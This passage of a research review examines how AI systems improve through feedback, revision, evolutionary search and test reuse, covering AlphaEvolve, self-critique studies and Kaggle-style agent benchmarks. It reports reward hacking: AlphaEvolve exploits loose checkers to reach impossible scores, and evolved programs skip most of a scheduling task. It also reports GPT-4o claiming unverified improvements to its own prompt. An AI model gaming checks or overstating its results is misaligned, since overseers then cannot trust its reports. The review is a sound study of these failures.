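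All these scores come from the best of the 20 rounds, which the researchers could identify only by checking the answers. A user without the answer key would not know which round to choose. Picking the best round can also raise the score by luck alone. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. If scores vary between rounds with a standard deviation of one question, the best of 20 rounds will be about 6 points above the average round.

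Comparing the rows is safer, because the models get the same 20 chances with each kind of feedback. The models' own critiques added 4.4 points on AIME, a little more than one question, and 1 point on GPQA Diamond. Token use on AIME was almost the same with and without critiques, so extra tokens do not explain the gain there. The gain was larger on one of the coding tests, where the average rose from 60.2% to 69.9%. The study did not compare revision with a vote over independent answers, the method that had beaten debate in the earlier experiments.

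The critic's knowledge limits how useful a critique can be. On BrowseComp-Plus, where questions require information from a document collection, most models did worse with self-critique than when revising without feedback. On OmniMath, GPT-5 reached 74.5% with critiques from the weaker GPT-5 mini, compared with 82.8% with feedback on whether each answer was right.

In runs of 50 rounds, most of the gains came in the first 20. On AIME, three models gained an average of 16.7% in those rounds and 2.2% in the remaining 30. On OmniMath, the gains were 21.2% and 3.5%.

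### What false feedback reveals

Feedback of any kind might help simply by prompting a model to think again. To test this, Tu and colleagues gave two models a fixed verdict after every attempt. In one version of the test the verdict was always "correct", and in the other it was always "incorrect". The scores are again the best over 20 rounds.

| Feedback | GPT-5 mini, AIME | o4-mini, AIME | GPT-5 mini, GPQA | o4-mini, GPQA |
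|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own critique | 93.3% | 91.1% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Always "correct" | 90.0% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 75.8% |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7% | 83.3% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

False feedback lowered scores by an average of 7.6 points on AIME and 2.6 on GPQA Diamond compared with self-critique. If the models had ignored the content of the feedback, the scores should differ only by chance. That is roughly what happened with GPT-5 mini, whose losses on GPQA Diamond amount to about one question. But o4-mini lost 17.8 points on AIME when the feedback always approved its answer, apparently because it kept early answers that it would otherwise have corrected.

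The test probably understates the harm from false feedback because it scores the best of 20 rounds. That round can come before the feedback took effect, so a model that later abandons its right answers may still score well. The comparison also changes two things at once, since a self-critique is both more detailed and more truthful than a fixed verdict. The true verdicts are clearer evidence that models use the content of feedback, because they had much the same form as the false ones. The average on GPQA Diamond reached 99.5% with true verdicts, whereas neither model exceeded 79.3% with false ones.

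The researchers also had GPT-5 classify 6,630 cases in which a wrong answer became right. It attributed 47.7% of them to the feedback, and its labels matched those of human raters fairly well. The sample leaves out answers that went from right to wrong, so it doesn't measure how often feedback made answers worse.

### Rewriting instructions without a score

A model can also revise the instructions it works under, which are a small part of the harness that some coding agents rewrite in full. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that apply to every conversation). Each model could draft a new version, try it out in test conversations it designed, and then adopt it or declare that it was finished. There was no outside score. In a third of the 54 runs, the model's task was to create a better version of itself, and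 it had to decide what "better" meant.

GPT-4o almost never stopped revising. Stroganov let one of its runs continue for 101 versions, and it was still making changes at the end. The prompts stayed at 200 to 300 words, but about 30% of the distinct words were new each time. In version 50, GPT-4o kept the eight sections of version 49 and replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". It justified the change by claiming a significant improvement in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation. It had not identified any failure that the new wording would fix, and in 531 test conversations it never compared two versions of a prompt on the same question.

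To check such claims, Stroganov generated new answers with the old and new prompts, then asked the same model to pick the better answer without telling it which prompt had produced each. A preference counted only if the model chose the same answer in both orders. For GPT-4o, none of the 20 comparisons met this standard. This is good evidence against large improvements, but a judge whose choice changes with the order every time could also miss small ones.

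When GPT-5.1's prompts were compared, the older version won eight times, the newer version won three times, and seven comparisons were undecided. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72% of its own drafts and always stopped within a few versions in this task. Its newer prompt won seven of ten comparisons, and most of those wins were for the first prompt it wrote. Across all models, a first self-written prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons. The models wrote 631 notes justifying their decisions but never considered that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance.

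### Whether a record of past attempts helps

When a program scores every attempt, the model no longer has to judge its own work, but it still has to make use of the results. *OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 19 models on 20 machine learning tasks and 10 hard combinatorial problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. The agents made the same number of attempts with and without access to their earlier solutions, scores and error messages.

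The main finding is that stronger models make better use of the history, mainly on the machine learning tasks, but still fall short of human experts. After 20 steps, GPT-4o did better with the history than without it on 18 of the 20 machine learning tasks, while two of the smallest models did so on only 6. On the combinatorial problems, GPT-4o did better with the history on only 4 of 10. An error message might indicate that a route is invalid but not how to repair it, and models often discarded the whole route instead of fixing the broken link.

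GPT-4o's results exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of task. Over all 19 models, the version with the history won 62% of the machine learning comparisons and 57% of the combinatorial ones. Many of the individual results are also weak evidence. For four models, the version with the history won exactly 14 of the 20 machine learning tasks, and if each comparison were a coin flip, 14 or more wins would occur about 6% of the time.

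GPT-4o's lead also depended on temperature, which controls how random its outputs are. In a separate test, GPT-4o won 13 to 7 at a temperature of zero, but lost 9 to 11 at 0.2 and tied at 0.8. Li and colleagues suggest that randomness disrupts fine adjustments. Another possible reason is that attempts without history are nearly identical at zero temperature, so the version without history gains little from making 20 attempts.

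Test reuse may also account for part of the gains in the machine learning results. The agent received its score on the held-out test set after each step, the final result came from the same set, and there was no hidden score.

### Training a model to revise

Models that revise poorly when asked may learn to do it better through training. RISE, a method from Qu and colleagues, starts from a model's own failed attempts. It follows each attempt with a better answer from a stronger model, or with the best of 16 new answers from the model itself. The model then trains on these sequences, with more weight on the better answers. In use, the model gets a fixed prompt to try again after every answer, and the final result is the most common answer across all turns.

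Before training, Llama 2 7B gained almost nothing from revision. It scored 11.1% on GSM8K after five turns, compared with 22.8% for a vote over five independent answers. After two rounds of training with a stronger model's help, it scored 55.0% with revision and 51.0% with voting. The share of correct answers that the model changed to incorrect ones also fell from turn to turn.

Scores kept improving beyond the number of turns used in training. After ten turns, revision reached 60.3%, compared with 57.2% for a vote over ten independent answers. But when Llama 3 8B trained only on its own best answers, five turns of revision scored 73.8%, below the 80.7% from voting. Revision has therefore beaten voting only with help from a stronger model, although the self-trained version had just one round of training.

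The ability to improve through revision transferred unevenly between datasets. A model trained on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, improved from 19.3% to 32.6% on GSM8K over five turns. A model trained on GSM8K barely improved with revision on MATH, where its accuracy rose from 4.3% to 4.4%.

In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025) trained models on one revision at a time. Their method, ExIt, stores earlier solutions and uses them as new starting points, favouring those from which some attempts succeed and others fail. It rewards each revision by how much it improves the solution. Some prompts ask for a substantially different approach, to keep the model from repeating the same small edits.

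In the maths experiments, stored solutions had been revised fewer than two times on average. Even so, the trained model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, kept correcting more answers than it spoiled after 16 revisions on most test sets. The exception was AIME 2025, where no training method produced meaningful gains from revision.

The continued gains were small. Over 16 revisions, ExIt's accuracy across all the maths tests rose by 2.0 points to 20.4%. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, gained 1.1 points and reached 18.7%. About half of the 1.7-point difference between the final scores came from ExIt's better first answers. Jiang and colleagues compared ExIt with other ways of training but not with a vote over 17 independent answers, which would use the same number of attempts.

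On machine learning competition tasks, where the models also received error messages, the ExIt model finished ahead of the ordinary one only because its first solutions were better. It finished with a score of 58.6 and the ordinary model with 48.0, but over 16 steps of greedy search it gained 8.4 points and the ordinary model gained 9.1.

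## Mathematical constructions, where the score is the goal

Some open problems in mathematics involve finding an object that a program can measure exactly. One is to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A short program can check that no circles overlap and then add up the radii. If an agent raises its record from 2.634 to 2.635, it has found a better packing, and anyone who checks it will get the same score.

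The score of a mathematical construction has no noise, so the best of many scores is not inflated. Reusing the test does no harm either, because the test is the whole problem rather than a sample of questions. Reward hacking remains possible if the checker accepts solutions that the problem doesn't allow. Luck can also produce a record, since the best of a thousand random packings is still a valid packing. It is therefore easy to show that the solution improved, but harder to show that feedback caused the improvement.

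### How AlphaEvolve searches

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe an evolutionary search system that Google DeepMind built for problems of this kind. The user supplies a scoring program and a simple starting program, and marks the parts of the code that may change. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent program from a database of scored programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
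2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A language model proposes an edit, usually as blocks of old code with their replacements. Gemini 2.0 Flash makes many quick proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro makes occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it, often starting with easy tests to weed out faulty programs cheaply.
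5. The program enters the database with its score. Later rounds favour high scorers, but the database also keeps programs of different kinds so that the search does not narrow too early.

For many mathematical problems, the evolving program is itself a search method. It receives the best construction so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials. The final construction often comes from a chain of these programs, where early ones make large gains and later ones fine-tune the result.

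The best-known result is a scheme AlphaEvolve found for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. It takes 48 multiplications of individual numbers, while applying a method from 1969 twice takes 49. The search works with decimal approximations, so the evaluator rounds every entry to the nearest whole or half number before checking the scheme. In total, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes.

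FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's 2023 predecessor, evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve edits files of several hundred lines and needs thousands of samples. FunSearch found larger cap sets, collections of grid points with no three in a line. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), this was one of the first language-model-driven results on an open problem.

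### One problem from its starting value to its record

Take a probability distribution on an interval of length 1/2, draw two numbers from it independently and add them. The sum lies in an interval of length 1, and some sums are likelier than others. The problem is to choose the distribution so that the peak of the sum's density is as low as possible. If f is the density of a single draw, the score is

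max over t of ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx,

and lower is better. Mathematicians call the question an autocorrelation inequality. AlphaEvolve first improved the record in May 2025 and did so again in a follow-up project, which Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*.

| Distribution | Peak of the sum's density |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 |
| An explicit formula, once conjectured to be the best possible | 1.5708 |
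| Best numerical search before AlphaEvolve | 1.5099 |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 1.5053 |
| AlphaEvolve, November 2025 | 1.5032 |
| Proven limit that no distribution can beat | 1.28 |

AlphaEvolve searched among step functions with steps of equal width. The sum's density is then a straight line between neighbouring grid points, so its peak lies at a grid point and a finite calculation can find it. The two records together closed about 3% of the gap between the earlier record and the proven limit, although the true optimum may lie well above that limit. The last improvement was not due to feedback alone, because it came after the researchers told AlphaEvolve about an optimisation method from earlier work.

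The cheapest way to beat the old record was to run an inexpensive model many times, which cost a few dollars in model fees. That model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token.

On a related inequality, where the score cannot exceed 1, the record depended heavily on how long the search ran. A quick AlphaEvolve experiment raised it from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two mathematicians then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust a function in the direction that improves it fastest. In response, Georgiev and colleagues let their own search run for several more hours. It also used gradient-based methods and reached 0.961, with a function of 50,000 steps.

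### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, both solved and open, and reported the failures too. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on 8. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that a specialist could have found any one of the results in a few months. The team needed a day or two for each, often in fields where none of them was an expert.

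The 36 matches are hard to interpret because some known results are already optimal, so no search could beat them, and in other cases the answer was probably in the language model's training data. For one classical inequality, AlphaEvolve proposed the optimal function, a bell curve, within two iterations. The researchers also disguised a problem about the density of prime numbers, telling the system only that the score was related to number theory. It rediscovered a key function from the field, but its bound of 0.938 fell short of the 0.9926 already in the literature.

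People also supplied part of the improvement. In one problem, the goal is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. AlphaEvolve could not beat the known bound of 2.6571 until the researchers gave it code for a classical family of such sets. It then reached 2.6390. On another problem, it found much better constructions once the researchers mentioned in the prompt that they were possible. Expert users consistently got better results than non-experts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

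### When the checker is looser than the problem

The first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted was another autocorrelation inequality, for which they let AlphaEvolve propose any function. The scoring program estimated the integrals by sampling the function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited this method and received an impossibly high score. The researchers wrote that they would now allow only bounded step functions with fixed steps.

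A tolerance for rounding errors can open a similar loophole. Terence Tao (2025), one of the four researchers, wrote in a blog post that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating" exploits in their checking code. One task was to find polygons in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Their first checker allowed distances that were only approximately equal, so it accepted configurations that did not solve the problem.

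Exact arithmetic closes such loopholes but is slower. For one inequality, the team compared a fast checker that used rounded decimals with a more reliable one that used exact fractions. For the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, they accepted a tiny total overlap, below about 10⁻²⁰, because a mathematical result guarantees that a valid arrangement then exists close by. Using this result, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

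The token comparison by Oved and colleagues also shows the benefit of strict checking. It covered two mathematical tasks, whose scorers checked the output fully and served as controls, and three computer systems tasks, whose scorers all accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In database scheduling, an exploit like the one in the first section gave evolution a fivefold lead over independent tries. The lead shrank to 2% when the researchers counted only complete schedules.

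### When a construction has to work more generally

Overfitting becomes possible again when the goal is a rule that works for every size of a problem, because AlphaEvolve can test the rule only on some sizes. In one experiment, it reproduced a published construction and improved on it slightly, using tricks that happened to work for small primes.

A proof can settle whether a rule holds in general. AlphaEvolve looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction within a finite grid. It scored each rule for building them by its average over many primes. In three dimensions, it found a slightly better rule for all primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved a formula for the size of the sets, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form a computer could check.

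Engineering problems rarely allow a proof of this kind, so hidden tests matter again. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and tested the new rule on recent workloads not used in the search. In use, it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication routine by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, but faster training does not by itself make the next version better at searching.

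### What feedback adds at equal cost

Novikov and colleagues tested whether evolution helped by giving the model the same starting program every time instead of its own earlier results. Averaged over three runs, this version did worse than the full system on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers.

A broader comparison is less favourable to evolution. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal tested three methods with $20 each on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, using the same prompts and models from the same family. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system. The second generated many programs independently and kept the best. The third, sequential sampling, generated programs in batches, prompting the model for each new batch with a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of score. The table shows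 five of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent tries | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation (as above) | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
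| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Across all nine problems, independent tries matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and sequential sampling on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so small differences mean little. Still, these results give little evidence that careful selection by score was worth its extra complexity. AlphaEvolve's large lead on kissing numbers does not settle the question, because it probably had a much bigger budget and more expert advice.

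How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. On an uncertainty inequality, all three methods and AlphaEvolve improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Mathematicians using yet another formulation had already reached 0.3283, so AlphaEvolve's 0.3521 was a record only for its own formulation. Expert hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with hints, but in only one of three without them.

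Oved and colleagues had more data per task, comparing 40 runs of 200 rounds for each of three evolutionary methods with a pool of 8,000 independent programs. As the first section reported, when both approaches used the same number of tokens, evolution had a large lead only on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. The researchers' explanation is that edits to a good arrangement keep improving it there, while on the other tasks writing a fresh program works almost as well. The $20 comparison is consistent with this, since sequential sampling beat independent tries by 9% on a Heilbronn problem and by only 0.1% on circle packing.

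Longer runs might favour evolution more. The evolutionary runs were still improving, while the last doubling of independent tries added nothing on circle packing and 1.4% on Heilbronn.

Evolution also did well outside mathematics, in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of control programs for mobile networks. In runs of 64 proposals, evolution kept improving the programs, while independent prompting gained little after the first few proposals. But the study gave both methods the same number of proposals, not the same number of tokens, which probably favoured evolution.

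### Training the model on the problem itself

AlphaEvolve's language model stays the same throughout a run, and only its prompts change. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) update the weights of gpt-oss-120b, an openly released OpenAI model, while it works on a single problem. At each step, their method, TTT-Discover, picks eight earlier solutions, has the model make 64 attempts from each and scores all 512. It then adjusts the weights to make the best attempts more likely. A run of 50 steps produces 25,600 attempts and costs about $500.

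To choose where to start, the method gives each stored solution s the value

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best score that any attempt starting from s has reached, and P(s) is higher for solutions that rank higher. n(s) is the number of times the search has expanded s or its descendants, T is the total number of expansions, and c sets the weight of exploration. The second term shrinks as n(s) grows, so the search also tries solutions it has rarely expanded.

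Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt a with score R(a) the weight

w(a) = exp(βR(a)) / average of exp(βR) over attempts from the same start.

Suppose three attempts score 1.0 and a fourth scores 1.1. With β = 30, the fourth has a weight of 3.48 and the others 0.17 each. The method subtracts 1 from each weight, so the update makes the fourth attempt much more likely and the others less likely. With β = 1, the fourth would have a weight of 1.08 and the others 0.97 each, and the model would learn little from the better attempt. A very large β makes training unstable, so the method sets β separately for each starting solution.

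One of the problems used to test TTT-Discover, posed by Paul Erdős, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. The best human bound was 0.380927. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover then reached 0.380876. TTT-Discover's result closes 2.6% of the gap between the human bound and the proven limit of 0.379005, compared with about 0.15% for AlphaEvolve's.

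It is less clear how much of this gain came from training. TTT-Discover did better than ThetaEvolve, an earlier method that also updates weights, with the same model and compute. This suggests that TTT-Discover's training objective and choice of starting points helped, but it does not separate the effect of training from that of search. A comparison with OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve that does not update the weights, could separate them, but OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of space before finishing its answer. The researchers also ran 25,600 independent tries, but those lack both training and the reuse of earlier solutions.

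Training on high scores can also lead a model to repeat safe ideas. *CURIO* (2026) counters this by adding a signal that favours exploration, based on how badly a second model predicts changes in the first model's internal state.

In a TTT-Discover run on a graphics processor program, the typical score of a batch rose during training. Later batches also started from better solutions, so the rise does not establish that the trained model had become better at improving them. Even if the trained model beat the original in a swap test, the gain might apply only to that problem, since the method is not designed to preserve or improve performance on others.

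## Machine learning competitions: how much test reuse inflates scores

A prediction model's score depends on which examples are in the test, unlike the score of a mathematical construction. Kaggle competitions show how much reusing the same test examples inflates scores, first for human entrants and more recently for AI agents.

### Two scores for every entry

Kaggle mixes a public and a private set of test examples and releases them together without the answers. Entrants submit predictions for all of them. The server scores both sets but shows only the public score (the visible score) until the competition ends. The private score (the hidden score) then decides who wins. Kaggle usually divides the examples at random, so neither set should be harder than the other, and a large gap between the two scores points to luck or test reuse.

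Blum and Hardt noted that entrants had long complained on Kaggle's forums that public scores were inflated. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined how common this was by comparing public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average gap was mostly within 2 points of zero and was negative about as often as positive. Test reuse would push the gap in one direction, so most of this variation was probably due to chance.

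Five competitions had larger gaps. One did not split its examples at random. The other four had little test data: a public set of 90 examples, private sets of 100 and 209, and a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

Test reuse should inflate scores most among the entries with the best public scores. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions, the top tenth scored about 1 point higher on the public set than on the private one. In a speech recognition competition, with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples, the top tenth scored slightly higher on the private set. One participant using the coin-tossing attack described earlier would score nearly 99% on a yes/no test of that size with that many submissions. The real submissions came from many teams, who were trying to recognise speech and did not pool their scores.

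There were still traces of test reuse. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random division of the test would produce a gap between public and private scores as large as the one they saw. In most of the largest competitions, large gaps were more common than chance predicts. They were most common in the top tenth and least common in each team's first submission, as test reuse would produce. But on a test with 200,000 examples, even a tiny gap is unlikely to arise by chance, and the effect was too small to change which entries ranked near the top. The researchers suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found a similar pattern on the site, with public and private scores generally moving in parallel, though with considerable variance.

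### New tests for old image classifiers

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and researchers spent almost a decade improving their models on the same 50,000 test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original collection procedure to obtain 10,000 new images. It also introduced a new test of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test.

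These falls look like the result of test reuse, but they could have three sources:

fall in accuracy = effect of test reuse + difference in difficulty + sampling error.

Sampling error accounts for only about 1 point. Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models to separate the other two causes. The newer models followed more years of tuning on the old test, so test reuse should have inflated their scores the most. Instead, the best models lost the least accuracy on the new test.

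| Test | Model | Old test | New test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

Across all the ImageNet models, accuracy on the new test was about 1.11 times accuracy on the old test, minus 20.2 points. Each point gained on the old test therefore came with slightly more than a point on the new one.

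A difference in difficulty explains the fall better than test reuse does. Paid workers judged whether each image showed its category, and the researchers used their agreement to measure how clear the image was. On new images with 73% agreement, close to the original test's 71%, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. On images with 93% agreement, it rose by 2.1 points. A modest change in how people pick the images can shift accuracy by about 14 points.

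The comparison cannot rule out that test reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount. The Kaggle study is stronger evidence on this point because its public and private examples usually came from the same pool.

### Why people overfitted so little

Scores on Kaggle and ImageNet were not inflated by anything close to the worst case described earlier. One reason may be that people submit similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If they had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%.

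When models are similar, picking the one with the highest test score benefits less from chance. Two models' scores differ only because of images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally accurate and these images make up a share d of n test images, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(d/n). For 50,000 images, this is 0.28 percentage points when d is 38% and 0.17 when d is 15%.

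Mania and colleagues calculate that the ImageNet test can measure the scores of about 257,000 models to within 1 point, with 95% confidence, without considering how similar the models are. Accounting for their similarity raises that number about fourfold. Both figures apply only when researchers choose models without looking at earlier test scores. If they do look, a comparable improvement requires stronger assumptions about how similar the models are.

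Recht and colleagues offer two other explanations. Researchers may behave as if they were using the Ladder, by building only on clear improvements. Standard training methods may also produce such a narrow range of models that few could fit a particular test by chance. The ImageNet results do not favour either explanation, and Mania and colleagues expect that several causes work together. None of these explanations requires the entrants to be human, but they all assume a fixed test that someone else scores.

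### How an agent competes

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues turned 75 Kaggle competitions into a test for AI agents (*MLE-bench*, 2024). Engineers picked the competitions by hand from 586 candidates (*AutoMLGen*, 2025). The benchmark splits each competition's training data into a new training set and a new private test set (*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, 2026). The agent usually has 24 hours to produce an entry, and its test score determines where it would have placed on the human leaderboard and whether it would have won a medal. The comparison is approximate because people earned their places on the original test, not the new one. At launch, the best agent won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

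With no public leaderboard, an agent on MLE-bench usually sets aside part of its training data as a validation set and uses its score on that set to guide its work. In many systems the agent chooses the validation examples, writes the scoring code and reports the result, so its validation score can be wrong in ways that a Kaggle entrant's public leaderboard score cannot. The agent usually submits the attempt with the highest validation score.

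### Rising validation scores and missed medals

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) measured how far validation and test scores diverge on 22 of the MLE-bench competitions. The agents used five-fold cross-validation, in which an agent splits its training data into five parts, trains on four, evaluates the model on the fifth, repeats this for each part and averages the results.

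One agent, AIDE, searches greedily. The researchers tracked how often it would have won a medal if judged on its validation scores, and how often it won one on its test scores. Over 24 hours, the validation medal rate kept rising, while the test medal rate levelled off and fell slightly. A greedy agent with better prompts kept improving for longer. In 90-hour runs, its test medal rate reached about 53% and then declined, although its validation scores continued to climb.

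Toledo and colleagues let the agents search as usual, then looked up the test score of every attempt and chose the final entry by that score. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent, which is substantial given that the best agent's normal rate was about 47%.

In another version, test scores also guided the search, which did not further improve results for the tree search or the evolutionary search. The two greedy agents gained 15.0 and 16.6 points in total, and the choice of the final entry accounted for more than 60% of that. So for most of the missed medals, the agents had already produced an entry that would have won one.

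Choosing better from the same attempts could gain at most the 9 to 13 points. No rule can beat picking the highest test score, and a rule that works without the test answers will do worse, because part of a high test score is luck. Suppose a medal requires a score of 80.0 and an agent has 20 solutions with a true quality of 79.5, whose test scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each solution has a 16% chance of winning a medal, but the best test score among the 20 has a 97% chance. The effect is smaller in practice because real attempts share much of their error, but some of the missed medals still depended on luck that an agent could not have predicted without the test answers.

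The same caution applies to a simpler remedy in the study, which is to let agents enter their three attempts with the highest validation scores and keep the best test result. This would raise their medal rate by about 10 percentage points. The gain suggests that good entries usually rank near the top by validation score, but an agent with only one entry would still have to choose among the three.

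Medal rates also exaggerate small errors. When many entries have nearly the same score, a tenth of a point can decide a medal, so the missed medals can't be compared directly with the 1-point gap in accuracy among Kaggle's top entries.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* reports that the files for three of the benchmark's competitions contain test answers that should be hidden, such as the labels for recordings of hand gestures. The maintainers have postponed the repairs to keep older results valid. When Toledo and colleagues ran their greedy agent on all 75 competitions, it won medals in at most 5% of its runs on each of these three, so it probably made little use of the answers. A model's training data may also include information about old Kaggle competitions, which would raise test scores without any useful search.

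### Test reuse or unreliable scoring

Toledo and colleagues described the growing gap as overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, suggests that test reuse was not the main cause. The researchers built an evolutionary agent that does not score its own attempts. Before each search, they split the available data into three parts, which stay fixed throughout. The agent trains on 80% of the data. A separate program scores every attempt on another 10%, whose answers the agent never sees, and these scores guide the search. The last 10% serves only to choose the final entry.

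The table shows the average percentile on the human leaderboard in 30 competitions. All three versions used eight graphics processors and the same language model.

| Time | Agent scores itself | Fixed hidden scoring | Independent tries, fixed hidden scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4 | 59.9 | 54.7 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 | 64.0 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 | 65.2 |

The agent made no progress after the first day with its own scoring, but kept improving with fixed hidden scoring, even with a fifth less training data. Under hidden scoring, its lead grew from 15.0 to 19.7 points (13.0 to 18.4 in the paper's text). Entering the attempt with the best test score would have added only about 4 points.

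Choosing the final entry by its score on the unused 10% worked only slightly better than choosing it by the scores that had guided the search. Entries chosen by the search scores also kept improving with time, but they should have got worse if the agent had been fitting its solutions to the particular examples used for those scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent scoring caused the earlier decline, though they expect that real overfitting could appear with more computing power.

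Their conclusion is plausible, but the new scoring kept the examples fixed, hid the answers and replaced the agent's own code all at once, so the experiment does not show which change mattered most. Ordinary noise that affects all attempts equally would normally slow progress, not reverse it. A decline suggests that worse solutions were receiving the most inflated scores. Faulty scoring code can cause this. In some runs, a bug gave an attempt a perfect validation score regardless of the data, so no later attempt could beat it.

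The last column of the table compares the two approaches at equal budgets. Independent tries nearly stopped improving after 24 hours, while the version that built on earlier attempts finished 10.8 points ahead. That lead is about twice its standard error, if the errors of the two averages are independent. Feedback therefore seems to help in long runs, provided the scores are reliable.

### Choosing the final entry

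Newer agents have smaller gaps. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* measured them on 29 competitions with GLM 5.2, an open model from 2026. Each method had 24 hours. For each method, the table shows the average percentile of the entry chosen by validation score and of the entry that did best on the test.

| Method | Selected entry | Best entry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
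| Single chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Greedy search | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Search balancing promising and neglected attempts | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The continuous session beat independent attempts by 5.1 points. Nearly all of the lead came from choosing better among the entries, since the best entries from both approaches were almost equally good. The session probably chose better because it tends to use the same validation examples throughout, which makes its scores comparable. Independent attempts each set aside different examples, so one attempt may score higher only because its examples were easier. The researchers suggest this explanation but have not tested it directly.

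Even within one competition, validation scores are a rough guide to test performance. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that these scores predicted which solution would do better on the test only 72.2% of the time.

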